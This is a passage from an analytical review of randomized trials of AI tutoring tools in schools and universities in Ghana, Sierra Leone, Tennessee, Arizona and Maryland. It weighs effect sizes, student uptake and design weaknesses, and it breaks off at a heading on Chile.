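A follow-up pilot in 2025, led by Edward Asiedu of the University of Ghana with Henkel and Hannah Horne-Robinson, fixed several weaknesses of the first trial. It included eight Rising Academies schools, four other low-cost private schools and five government schools, with about 2,500 students expected in grades 6 to 9. The team planned to use questions from an established international mathematics test and to account for having assigned classes instead of individual students.

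Its main purpose was to test whether Rori works without close supervision. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the 2023 trial had "rigorous oversight in controlled environments", and staff visited schools often to check that they were running the sessions. Few government schools could expect that much oversight.

Even with 17 schools, the pilot was too small to confirm the earlier result. The team calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only effects of 0.49 SD or more, so it could easily miss a true effect of 0.36 SD. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* shows that the team originally planned to recruit 24 schools.

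The registry entry contains no results. A larger trial is planned with 45 schools and about 8,100 students. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* says the pilot showed that the program was feasible, but gives no figures for learning. The 2023 result therefore has no published replication.

### Scheduled time, an adult and set content

Copilot is a general-purpose chatbot and Rori mostly moves students through prepared exercises, but the programs around them were much more alike than the software. Both gave students a fixed time to study and put a teacher in the room, so students did not have to find the time or motivation themselves. Both also chose the topic in advance, through the lesson guide in Nigeria and Rori's sequence of lessons in Ghana, so a student who did not know what to ask could still make progress.

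Rori's own records suggest that students are more likely to finish a conversation when they are supervised. Students finished 60 percent of the growth mindset conversations when Levonian and Henkel tried them in supervised classrooms, compared with 39 percent when they released them to people using Rori outside school. Supervision may not explain the whole gap, because the students were different and the conversations could run slightly longer outside school.

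Programs with these features can also produce large gains without a language model. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial of an after-school program in India that used older adaptive software. Over four and a half months, it raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi, close to the effects in Ghana and Nigeria. The Indian students also got extra study time, so that trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the added hours either. But it does show that gains of this size are not evidence that generative AI was responsible. Neither African trial tested giving students Copilot or Rori to use at home, with no timetable and no teacher.

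## Sierra Leone: Gemini in teacher-led mathematics lessons

In Nigeria and Ghana, students with a chatbot also got extra hours of study, so we don't know how much of their gain came from the chatbot. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, an education technology organization, designed a trial in Sierra Leone that avoids this problem. They report in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) that students used Google's chatbot Gemini in half of their ordinary mathematics lessons, while control students had all their lessons in the usual way. By design, the program added no class time, and the Gemini students still scored higher.

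### Two lessons out of four

The trial ran from October 6 to December 5, 2025, in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. It covered 1,763 students aged 13 or older, in 16 grade 7 and 32 grade 8 classrooms. Each class had four mathematics periods a week. The team asked teachers of the Gemini classes to use Gemini in two of those periods, or 90 minutes a week, for a total of 12 hours over eight weeks.

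The team randomized by classroom, drawing lots within each school and grade to assign 24 classrooms in total to Gemini and 24 to the control group. Comparing classes in the same school and grade made the trial much more precise. In their analysis plan, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar calculated that 35 percent of the variation in starting scores lay between classrooms, but about 7 percent when they compared classes within a school and grade. With 30 students per class, clustering would multiply the variance of the estimate by about 11 at the first figure, but multiplies it by 3 at the second.

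All the teachers took the same one-day training before a lottery decided which of them would teach with Gemini, so the gain cannot come from training that only one group received.

Students used Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini app in which the chatbot mostly asks questions and suggests next steps. The team restricted the student accounts to this mode. Students had Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and, after Google updated the app, Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three.

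### How a lesson ran

Before each Gemini lesson, the teacher chose learning objectives, wrote opening prompts for students to type, and prepared the beginnings of questions to write on the chalkboard. The teacher could include the grade and country in the prompts so that Gemini would reply at the right level.

The lesson had four parts. The teacher introduced the objectives and checked what students already knew. Pairs of students then worked through the topic with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer. Next, the class discussed what the pairs had found, and finally the teacher summarized the main points.

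In each pair, one student, the "driver", typed while the other, the "navigator", took notes and helped think through the questions. They swapped roles at the next lesson. The teacher walked around, kept pairs on task and helped those who could not work out what to ask. In focus groups after the trial, nine teachers described pairing a stronger student with a weaker one.

Teachers in those focus groups also described how much help the students needed. Eleven mentioned problems with reading and writing, and three said Gemini's replies were too long for weak readers. Five said pairs got different questions from Gemini on the same topic, which made it hard to guide the whole class. One teacher described students calling for help "from all angles." In another class, a student accepted Gemini's offer to teach the laws of indices in Krio, a language spoken across the country.

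EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed a field monitor at each of the 12 schools for the whole trial. The monitors charged devices, fixed technical problems, recorded canceled lessons and watched for Gemini use in control classes. The team told them to stay out of the classroom unless something broke. However, the trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), describes staff who would be in schools daily and would also support lesson delivery. Most schools have nobody in this role, and the lack would matter, since nine teachers complained about the internet or the power supply.

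### The gain and its uncertainty

The intent-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD, with a 95 percent range from 0.027 to 0.488. An effect of that size would move the median student to about the 60th percentile, and the team equates it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Students who started stronger in mathematics gained more.

The range extends from almost no benefit to well above the 0.31 SD in Nigeria. Ogando Portela and colleagues had calculated that the trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.257 SD or more, so the result is close to the smallest effect it could reliably detect. Significant results from trials like this tend to be somewhat too high, because a lower estimate would not have reached significance.

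The analysis plan named two main estimates and committed the team to interpreting them jointly. The first uses only final test scores and includes everyone who took that test. The second adjusts for starting scores in mathematics and reading, so it leaves out students who missed the first test. The plan also included a comparison of gains as a check. The results, with standard errors in brackets, were:

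| | Students | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1,637 | 0.216 (0.137) |
| Adjusted for starting scores | 1,423 | 0.258 (0.115) |
| Difference in gains | 1,423 | 0.317 (0.146) |

The first, unadjusted estimate is not statistically significant, since its 95 percent range runs from about −0.06 to 0.49. The team put it in an appendix and reported only the second, adjusted estimate in the summary. The omission is less serious because the two estimates are close and the adjusted one is probably better. The control classes happened to start about 0.17 SD ahead in mathematics, which would make an unadjusted comparison too low. But a reader who saw both estimates would be less sure that the effect is above zero, which is presumably why the team planned to interpret them together.

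Some students also left or joined during the term. Of the 1,547 who took the first test, 124 missed the last one, and another 214 students took only the last one. The Gemini classes kept 93.3 percent of their original students and the control classes kept 90.7 percent, a much smaller gap than in Nigeria. If scores are normally distributed, the lower Lee bound would be only about 0.07 SD below the main estimate, so departures cannot explain most of the gain. Judging by the published totals, about the same number of newcomers joined each group, so there is no sign that students sought out the Gemini classes.

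The difference between grades is harder to dismiss. The estimated effect was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.078 SD in grade 7, a small but statistically significant loss, so the whole gain came from grade 8. The loss may be a fluke, because grade 7 had only 16 classrooms and the standard error of 0.037 looks too small for so few. Still, the grade 7 results provide no evidence that the program helped younger students. The team does not explain the gap. It found no clear sign that better readers gained more, which would have been an obvious explanation.

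### Twelve hours of use

According to attendance records, 69 percent of students in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours. The team estimated a treatment-on-the-treated effect of 0.380 SD for completing 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 0.040 to 0.719.

The 0.380 figure comes mostly from dividing 0.258 by 0.69, which assumes the lessons had no effect on a student who attended for 11 hours. That is hard to believe, and if such students gained something, the figure is too high.

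The team also estimated the effect per hour of use, which was 0.016 SD. At that rate, 12 hours would add about 0.19 SD, half of the 0.38 SD estimate. This calculation assumes that every hour helps equally, which may also be wrong, but it doesn't ignore students below an arbitrary cutoff. Google's announcement of the results, *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, presents the 0.38 SD as a bigger gain among students who reached the recommended amount of use. A school planning 12 hours of lessons should expect a gain closer to 0.19 SD.

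The 69 percent uptake is impressive for schools with unreliable power, but it mostly reflects whether teachers ran the sessions and students came to school. In Port Loko, teachers scheduled the sessions, and students used Gemini because that was the day's lesson. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) is therefore wrong to compare this figure with the 5 percent typical of voluntary educational software.

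The logged hours also suggest that class time may not have been equal. Four periods a week come to about three hours, or 24 hours over eight weeks. Some classes logged more than 24 hours with Gemini, so they either used it in nearly all of their mathematics lessons or also met outside the timetable. The team mentions that several classes used it for several hours a week more than requested, which would not fit into three hours. Some Gemini students therefore probably got extra mathematics. So did at least one control class, whose teacher organized additional sessions to help it keep up. The amounts are unknown but unlikely to match the 13 extra hours that the average Nigerian student received.

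### What students and Gemini wrote

The team recorded 113,344 messages in 7,421 conversations. It used a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to sort conversations by what students were trying to do and to sort Gemini's messages by type.

Conversations in which students mainly sought direct answers accounted for 5.0 percent of all messages, and those aimed at building understanding or skill accounted for 91.4 percent. Of Gemini's messages, 76.4 percent contained questions that led students toward the next step, and 2.1 percent contained direct solutions.

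Measuring by volume gives long conversations more weight. A pair that asked for an answer, got it and stopped would add little to the total, so the share of conversations that sought answers could be higher than 5 percent. Ghahramani incorrectly describes the 91.4 percent as a share of conversations.

Answer-seeking conversations fell from 25 percent of the volume in the first week to 10 percent in the second and 3 percent in the third. Ghahramani gives 10 percent for the final week, but *Teaching with Gemini* reports 6 percent. Either way, students seem to have learned quickly that Guided Learning rarely gives solutions. But teachers wrote the opening prompts, so the figures partly reflect what teachers told students to type.

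Students using the same mode in India behaved somewhat differently. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) reports early figures from a trial in City Montessori School classrooms in Lucknow, where students sought understanding in nearly three out of four conversations. If the measures are comparable, the Indian students sought answers more often than those in Sierra Leone, even though the software was designed to behave the same way.

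The logs show that Gemini mostly withheld answers, but they don't show whether this raised scores. Because students shared devices and changed them between lessons, the team could not match conversations to test results, so it could not check, for example, whether students who kept asking for answers learned less.

Judging by the logs, typing played a small part in these lessons. At 15 hours per student and two students to a device, the total works out to around 17 messages per hour on each device. If students wrote half of them, each pair sent Gemini a message about every seven minutes. They presumably spent the rest of the time reading, talking to each other, taking notes and listening to the teacher.

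### Gemini or the lesson around it

The Gemini and control lessons differed in more than the chatbot, even though both groups of teachers received the same training. The team wanted control classes to continue as before, and monitors were to report any teacher who used the Gemini lessons' methods in them. Gemini students therefore also got clear objectives, prepared questions, pair work and a class discussion, all of which could raise scores without a chatbot. Fourteen teachers described moving from lecturing to helping students at their tables. The team writes that the teachers' contributions were as essential as Gemini's.

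As in Nigeria, the trial lacked a third group. Here, that group would have had the same four-part lesson with a worksheet instead of Gemini. The trial therefore supports the whole package but provides little evidence about the chatbot alone. But schools may well adopt only the chatbot. Meltzer (2026) reported in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* that Guided Learning will become the default chatbot in Google Classroom, Google's software for managing classes.

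Many teachers taught both Gemini and control classes. This meant that a good teacher helped both groups, but also that methods could easily spread between them. The only incidents monitors recorded were two in which a control student sat in on part of a Gemini lesson, but one control teacher told a focus group that they constantly consulted the colleague who taught the Gemini class. Thirteen teachers also described using Gemini to prepare lessons, and some of that preparation may have reached control classes.

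The team argues that such spillovers would only shrink the measured effect. That is true of ideas that spread to control classes, but a teacher who spent longer preparing the Gemini lessons might have had less time for the control class, which would make the measured effect too large.

Excitement could also have inflated the result. Teachers in every focus group described students' enthusiasm, saying that some rushed to class and asked for more time in the computer lab. Control students pressed to join them. Students who are excited about tablets may attend more often and work harder for a few weeks, whatever is on the screen, while those left out may lose interest. The logs show no obvious fading during the trial, since conversations grew from about 10 messages in the second week to 22 in the last full week, but nine weeks is a short time for a novelty to wear off.

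Fab AI has registered two larger trials of Guided Learning in India. Valdes Aspillaga (2025) describes a mathematics trial with 100 classrooms in seven City Montessori schools, which randomized classes within each teacher's own set. This removes differences between teachers from the comparison, but not the problem of how teachers divide their time. The registration contains no results. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) describe a science trial with 240 classrooms and about 9,000 students, which should detect an effect as small as 0.144 SD. Both trials compare Gemini lessons with standard ones, and neither includes a group that gets the structured lessons without Gemini.

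## Tennessee: two years of Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

In Hamilton County, Tennessee, Khanmigo was an optional tool that students could use alongside mathematics exercises, whereas in Sierra Leone working with Gemini was the day's lesson. Oreopoulos and Low followed remedial students in 18 Hamilton County middle schools from 2024 to 2026, in what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. Students mostly ignored the tutor. The program raised scores a little, but most of the gain probably came from the exercises.

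Causal evidence on AI in schools is new in the United States. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Stanford's SCALE Initiative, listed no causal studies of AI tools for American schoolchildren in its March edition and five in its November edition.

### Same sessions, different practice

Middle schools in Hamilton County give students who are behind in mathematics an extra daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades for the program. Students in those grades spent the session on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and short videos. The district tests all students three times a year with an exam called MAP, and Khan Academy used each student's MAP scores to choose exercises at the right level.

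Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, runs on OpenAI's models. Khan Academy configured it to ask questions and give hints about the exercise on the screen without giving the answer. For most of the trial, students opened it by clicking an icon or a suggested prompt on the exercise page.

In the other grades, teachers continued their usual remedial work, which included small-group teaching, worksheets, and practice programs without a chatbot, such as Waggle, IXL, Zearn and DeltaMath. Four of the 18 schools used no software in these sessions, four used only software, and ten combined software with other work. Both groups attended 94 percent of their sessions, so the program added no study time, unlike the programs in Nigeria and Ghana. The trial measured the effect of Khan Academy with Khanmigo against that of other remedial mathematics, often done on a computer, with a teacher in the room.

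The program grades may also have had more support. The trial's registry entry, Oreopoulos's *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), describes plans for mandatory teacher training, a project manager, and weekly meetings between session supervisors and coaches or school leads. Any gain from this support would count toward the program's estimated effect.

### A small gain, mostly in the second year

Assignment to the program raised MAP scores by an average of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. That would move a student from the 20th percentile to just above the 21st. Over a school year, the intent-to-treat effects, with standard errors in brackets, were:

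| | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|
| First year | 0.020 (0.035) |
| Second year | 0.084 (0.041) |
| Both years combined | 0.062 (0.035) |

The abstract's "0.06 to 0.08" a year covers the combined and second-year figures but not the first year, when the effect was close to zero. The difference between the years could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect more practice, since students in the program grades averaged 5.7 hours on Khan Academy in the first year and 10.8 in the second.

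These SDs measure the spread of scores among all students in the study's schools. Remedial students' scores vary less, so dividing by the control group's SD raises the second-year effect to 0.116.

The estimated effect is 0.14 SD for students who took part throughout the second year. Students leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve, and if those who left kept some of the benefit, this estimate is too high. On the Khan Academy blog, Sal Khan suggested reading it as the benefit of his program over other educational software. That is only partly right, because most of the schools also used teaching or worksheets in their control sessions.

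The evidence that the effect is above zero is fairly weak. Oreopoulos and Low checked their uncertainty with a resampling method, which gave a 5.1 percent probability of a result at least this large if the program had no effect. Unlike in Nigeria, no single school produced the result. Leaving out any one school gives an estimate between 1.1 and 1.6 percentile ranks.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, also set out their detailed analysis plan late, in May 2026, after four of the five terms, although they write that they chose which schools to exclude before analyzing outcomes. The plan lists Tennessee's annual state test as a second main outcome, but the August paper does not yet include those scores. MAP scores determined which exercises students got, so the practice may have matched the MAP exam unusually well. The state scores matter because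 that test has no such link to Khan Academy.

The Khanmigo license costs about $15 per student per year, and the schools were already paying for the sessions, so even a small gain could be worth the cost. Intensive human tutoring usually has larger effects but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### Did Khanmigo add anything to the exercises?

No grade used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low instead turned to an earlier estimate of how much students learn from Khan Academy without AI, as measured by the same MAP exam. Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), including Oreopoulos, based that estimate on differences in practice between classrooms.

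Eames and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where practice most efficiently led to mastery of new skills. In the Tennessee trial, the estimated gain was 0.0072 SD per hour, between those two figures. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI tutor.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than saying that the tutor had no effect. The 95 percent range for the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour. At the top of that range, an hour with Khanmigo available would have the same effect as three average hours without it, while at the bottom the whole program would have almost no effect.

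The benchmark is also uncertain. The earlier study did not randomly assign classrooms to practice more, so part of its estimate may reflect differences between classrooms. It also found smaller gains per hour for weaker students, so the right benchmark for remedial students may be below 0.0047, in which case Khanmigo could account for more of the gain. But Tennessee's supervised sessions may have made each hour of practice more productive, with or without AI. Practice may also have replaced different activities in the two studies.

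The trial did not measure what the tutor added, so Barshay (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, that it "didn't add anything."

Within the program grades, Oreopoulos and Low found that students who mastered more skills per week had higher final scores, given their starting scores. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this association disappeared when the researchers compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. They take this as a sign that practice mattered more than chatting. But a good tutor would presumably help students master more skills, and comparing students with equal mastery would hide that benefit. The researchers treat these results as descriptive, since nobody randomly assigned students to chat more.

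A companion experiment in the same district, which also tested the mastery rule, gives more direct evidence. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied more than 6,000 middle school students, randomly assigning some to a practice program with an AI tutor and others to the same program without AI. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. On a short test a week later, they had a small advantage that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An AI tutor can therefore help students with the problem at hand, at least when the software brings it into the exercise, but even then lasting gains are unproven.

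### How often students asked for help

Oreopoulos and Low matched students' messages from the second year to records of the students' exercises. The data cover 563 students in 16 schools and about 100,000 exercise sessions. Each session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

Khanmigo received at least one message from 96 percent of students, but the median student wrote to it on only 33 percent of the days they practiced. Students made a mistake or started over in more than half of the exercise sessions. A tutor should be most useful in those sessions, but the median student sent a message in only 17 percent of them.

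When students did write after a mistake, the exchange was usually short, with a median of three student messages. A few long conversations raised the average to 6.5. Across all exercise sessions, the messages broke down as follows:

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
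| A low-effort reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the mathematics | 9.3% |

The 14.5 percent includes messages in which students asked what "perpendicular" means or explained why an angle had to be 60 degrees. That is about 24 messages per student over the school year. The unrelated messages included requests for jokes and an essay on the history of pizza.

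The bare answers are harder to interpret. Khanmigo asks questions like "What are the side lengths?", so a student who is following along will naturally reply with numbers. These messages could come from students who were thinking hard or guessing. They do show that students seldom put their confusion into words. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way."

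Students who ignored Khanmigo could still watch Khan Academy's videos, and a student in a group of six could ask the teacher. Barshay writes that students "largely stopped using" the tutor when it refused to give answers, but Oreopoulos and Low did not test whether the refusals were the reason. Among students still in the remedial sessions, chats held steady at about 2.6 a week between fall 2025 and spring 2026. Their practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week, so they used the tutor a little less per minute of practice.

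Having to click to open Khanmigo did little to deter students. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open by default shortly after an exercise page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo further after the trial. Khan told Barshay that it now writes little until a student has tried a problem, then offers help automatically after a wrong answer. He also plans to let a corrected problem count toward a student's required correct answers even if Khanmigo helped. That might raise use, but credit for work done with AI may have encouraged copying in Turkey.

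### Would more use have raised scores?

Low uptake probably limited how much Khanmigo could help students in Tennessee, because a tutor can't correct a misunderstanding if the student never writes to it. But students might not have learned much more even if they had used Khanmigo more often. In Turkey, students used GPT Tutor regularly and still did no better on the exam than students with textbooks.

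*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools that set aside time for it. According to LA School Report, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, adding human tutors to encourage the children raised their use of the software but not their achievement. The extra use may have been too small to raise achievement, but the result is still a reason to measure learning directly instead of assuming that it will follow from use.

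### The 5 percent problem

Low use was a problem for educational software long before chatbots. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt examined studies in which popular mathematics programs seemed to produce large gains. Researchers at Khan Academy, for example, reported an effect of 0.26 SD among students who used the site as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7 percent of the students in their study did so. If those students really gained 0.26 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.01 SD.

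Even the 0.26 SD may partly reflect how motivated the students were. Holt suggests that these students might have done equally well with any practice program, including one on paper. He also cites a study of the program Zearn in Washington, DC, in which the heaviest users were more likely to come from high-income areas.

Hamilton County largely solved this problem for the exercises by scheduling time for them. Students in the program grades averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, even counting those who had left the remedial sessions. But students were only required to practice during the sessions. Writing to Khanmigo was still voluntary, so the same problem occurred there.

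### Goblins: problems assigned by teachers

In Deer Valley, Arizona, teachers had more control over what students did with the software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice website that the district offered to 6,000 middle school students in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems and could upload their own. An AI tutor then helped students step by step, using text, speech or a shared whiteboard. It could appear as a cartoon version of the student's teacher and speak Spanish and six other languages.

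Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year. They scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the study, suspects that talking to the avatar made students want to use it. Barshay adds that having teachers choose the work may have helped. But two problems a week is light use, and only 6 percent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

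Arizona's 0.11 SD is not comparable with Tennessee's 0.084. In Tennessee, a lottery determined which grades got the program, and the estimate includes students who barely used it. In Arizona, teachers decided whether to assign Goblins, and students decided how much of the work to finish. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the Arizona study, explains in a post, *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), that its evaluations compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not.

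Researchers can match students only on what schools record. Suppose two students had the same test score last spring, but this year one does all the assigned work and the other often misses school. The first will solve more Goblins problems and will probably score higher in the spring, even if Goblins has no effect. Similarly, teachers who assign practice every week may also teach better in other ways. But the district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, which could make the estimate too low. The 0.11 SD is therefore a correlation, and it could be higher or lower than the true effect. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial to measure that effect.

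## Maryland and Chile: AI assistants added to university courses

In Tennessee, students mostly ignored an AI tutor and their scores rose slightly. At the University of Maryland, most students also ignored one, but final grades were much lower in the courses that offered it. In a Chilean econometrics course, emails promoting an AI assistant had no detectable effect on exam grades, while emails explaining how to study with it raised them. The Chilean trial gives some support to the idea that access without guidance harms students and that guidance fixes the problem, but the Maryland result is hard to attribute to the assistant at all.

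### The Maryland trial

Maryland's information technology division built a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant for the university's course website. Barshay reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted a trial before releasing it to all 40,000 students. She asked Jing Liu, who also led the Arizona study of Goblins, to run one. Rice co-wrote the paper on the trial, so any bias would presumably have favored the assistant.

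The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used retrieval-augmented generation. When a student asked a question, software searched materials the instructor had selected, such as slides and readings, and added relevant passages to the prompt so the model could answer from course content.

Instructors could choose between direct-instruction mode, the default, in which the assistant answered the question, and tutor mode, in which it guided the student toward an answer. Only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term, so the trial mostly tested direct-instruction mode.

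In fall 2025, the team grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 to offer the assistant. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects including English, mathematics and biology. Instructors who offered the assistant got setup instructions, videos, suggested talking points and a weekly email about how much their students used it. Their students got links to a guide, but nobody had to use the assistant.

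Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant when sections of the same course were compared. A loss of that size would move the median student to about the 36th percentile. The estimated losses were larger among first-generation students. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, which implies a 95 percent range from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero.

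In Maryland, homework scores were no higher with the assistant and may have been lower. In Turkey, practice scores rose sharply while exam scores fell. If Maryland students had been copying homework answers from the assistant, their homework scores should have risen too.

### Did the assistant displace other study?

Students' use of the course website differed even more than their grades did. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant viewed fewer pages (0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (0.51 SD). Their recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, quizzes and assignment submissions, was 0.90 SD lower. The differences across all courses were similar.

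Liu and colleagues suspect displacement, in which a new tool replaces other study. Some displacement would be harmless. For example, page views fall when students ask the assistant for an essay's due date instead of opening the syllabus. But a student who skips a quiz or a discussion loses the practice that the instructor meant it to provide.

Students may also have asked staff for less help. In the classes with the assistant, users were more likely than non-users to report asking instructors fewer questions about course content and sending them fewer messages. That could affect the whole class, because instructors learn from questions what students have misunderstood. However, users and non-users may have differed before the term began, so the survey cannot show that the assistant caused the change.

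Students mostly used the assistant to get information, explanations or solutions, which made up about 73.8 percent of requests. Another 11.3 percent involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7 percent sought feedback on the student's own work. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a pseudonymous newsletter post (L O L G O P, 2026), reports 3,460 requests in total, so only about 24 asked for feedback. Because the largest category combines explanations with solutions, it doesn't show how often students were outsourcing their assignments.

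If the two groups were about the same size, 3,460 requests is roughly three per student with access over the semester. That seems too little use to displace so much other study.

### Could an assistant that few students used lower everyone's grades?

Only about 15 percent of the students with access used the assistant even once. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) considers this the trial's most important finding and notes that the abstract left it out. He adds that about 40 percent of users had only one session, and that most of the use came from one or two science and mathematics courses. He would expect a tool that so few students used to have no measurable effect, and he thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

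Dividing the average loss by uptake shows the problem. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, then across all courses each user's loss would have to be about

0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

That would take a student from the middle of the class to around the 3rd percentile, in many cases after a single session.

The same division gives a loss of about 6 SD per user for participation, which is close to impossible because participation can't fall below zero. If the average student's participation were two SDs above zero and every user stopped participating, the average would fall by only 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 SD, a third of the reported drop.

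Either the assistant affected many students who never used it, or something else caused most of the difference. L O L G O P reports that grades were lower among non-users too, and suggests that an official assistant made AI seem more acceptable. Students might then have used ChatGPT for their coursework. But students in the control classes could also use ChatGPT, so this explanation works only if a new link on a course page changed students' habits a great deal.

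It is more plausible that instructors changed what they did. An instructor with an AI assistant might hold fewer review sessions or tell students to take their questions to the chatbot, which would affect the whole class. Low uptake, Bartanen's reason for dismissing the findings, is therefore not quite enough on its own to rule out real harm. But non-users would also have lower grades if the instructors who got the assistant happened to grade more strictly.

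### Thirty instructors and their grades

The lottery assigned instructors, not students, so the trial is much smaller than 2,379 students would suggest. Each instructor had about 79 students in the study. If a tenth of the variation in grades lies between instructors, the formula for cluster randomization gives a factor of

1 + (79 − 1) × 0.1 = 8.8

and the margin of error on the assistant's effect is about a quarter of an SD. If a fifth of the variation lies between instructors, the margin is about a third of an SD. The 0.29 SD loss is close to the limit of what chance could produce in either case. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses, which helps, but it also leaves fewer instructors, so one strict grader counts for more.

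Grades can also change when instructors redesign their courses. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) compared grades before and after chatbots became widely available. Average grades rose by 0.25 grade points in courses whose instructors had changed nothing, and by only 0.01 in the others, where many instructors had moved work and assessments into the classroom. The first group had only two instructors, so the size of the gap means little. But if some Maryland instructors replaced take-home assignments with in-class exams after learning that their students would have an AI assistant, grades could have fallen without students learning any less.

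Instructors affect recorded participation even more directly. An instructor who sets ten online quizzes will generate more recorded participation than one who gives the same quizzes on paper. A few such differences among 30 instructors could produce a large gap. They would also reduce page views and active days, so the three measures are not independent evidence of displacement.

The choice of sample matters less, though it affected how strong the result looked. The abstract of the team's October version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), reported the 0.37 SD loss in grades for sections of the same course but omitted the smaller, less certain estimate for all courses. A later draft added that estimate, a loss of 0.29 SD, and its weaker statistical significance. It also changed the claim that a tutor "may displace" engagement to "may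 reduce" it. Emphasizing sections of the same course is reasonable, because two merely similar courses may grade differently.

In a conference notice, *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, Clark, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) describe a study with over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, which is larger than that full sample. The larger numbers may include everyone the team recruited. But if some instructors left after learning which group they were in, random assignment would no longer guarantee that the remaining groups were comparable.

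The trial is good evidence that few students will use an assistant just because it appears on their course website, but weak evidence that the assistant lowered their grades. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university has still not released the assistant more widely.

### Comparing classes with their own past

A larger trial avoided much of the uncertainty about instructors and found the opposite result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, randomly assigned classes to introduce AI tools immediately or at least one term later. They compared each class's exam scores with scores from earlier terms when the same instructor taught the same course.

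Suppose one instructor has always set harder exams than another. After the first instructor introduces AI, their exam average rises from 70 to 74, while the second instructor's rises from 78 to 79 without it. The AI class is still 5 points behind, but its average rose by 3 points more. Difference-in-differences compares these changes instead of the latest averages, which removes any gap between instructors that stays the same from term to term.

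Li and colleagues also excluded curved grades, because curving every class to the same average hides any change in learning. Their main results used only supervised, in-person exams. AI raised scores by 0.32 SD (95 percent range 0.06 to 0.59) in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) in the analysis of class averages. The study found no detectable change in engagement, which instructors measured in different ways, such as attendance or homework completion. The largest drop within the range for that estimate is 0.35 SD, much smaller than the 0.90 SD drop in participation at Maryland.

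These results don't refute the Maryland trial, because the tools were very different. The instructors got regular technical help and designed their own tools, including practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before getting the answer. Another late decision was to exclude ten classes because students might have been able to use AI on the exams. This rule was sensible, but the team had not registered it in advance.

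*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* describes a trial in an introductory marketing course. The tutor was closer to Maryland's tool and also used retrieval-augmented generation. Students with the tutor did not differ significantly from the control group in academic performance or interest in the course.

### Two sets of emails in Chile

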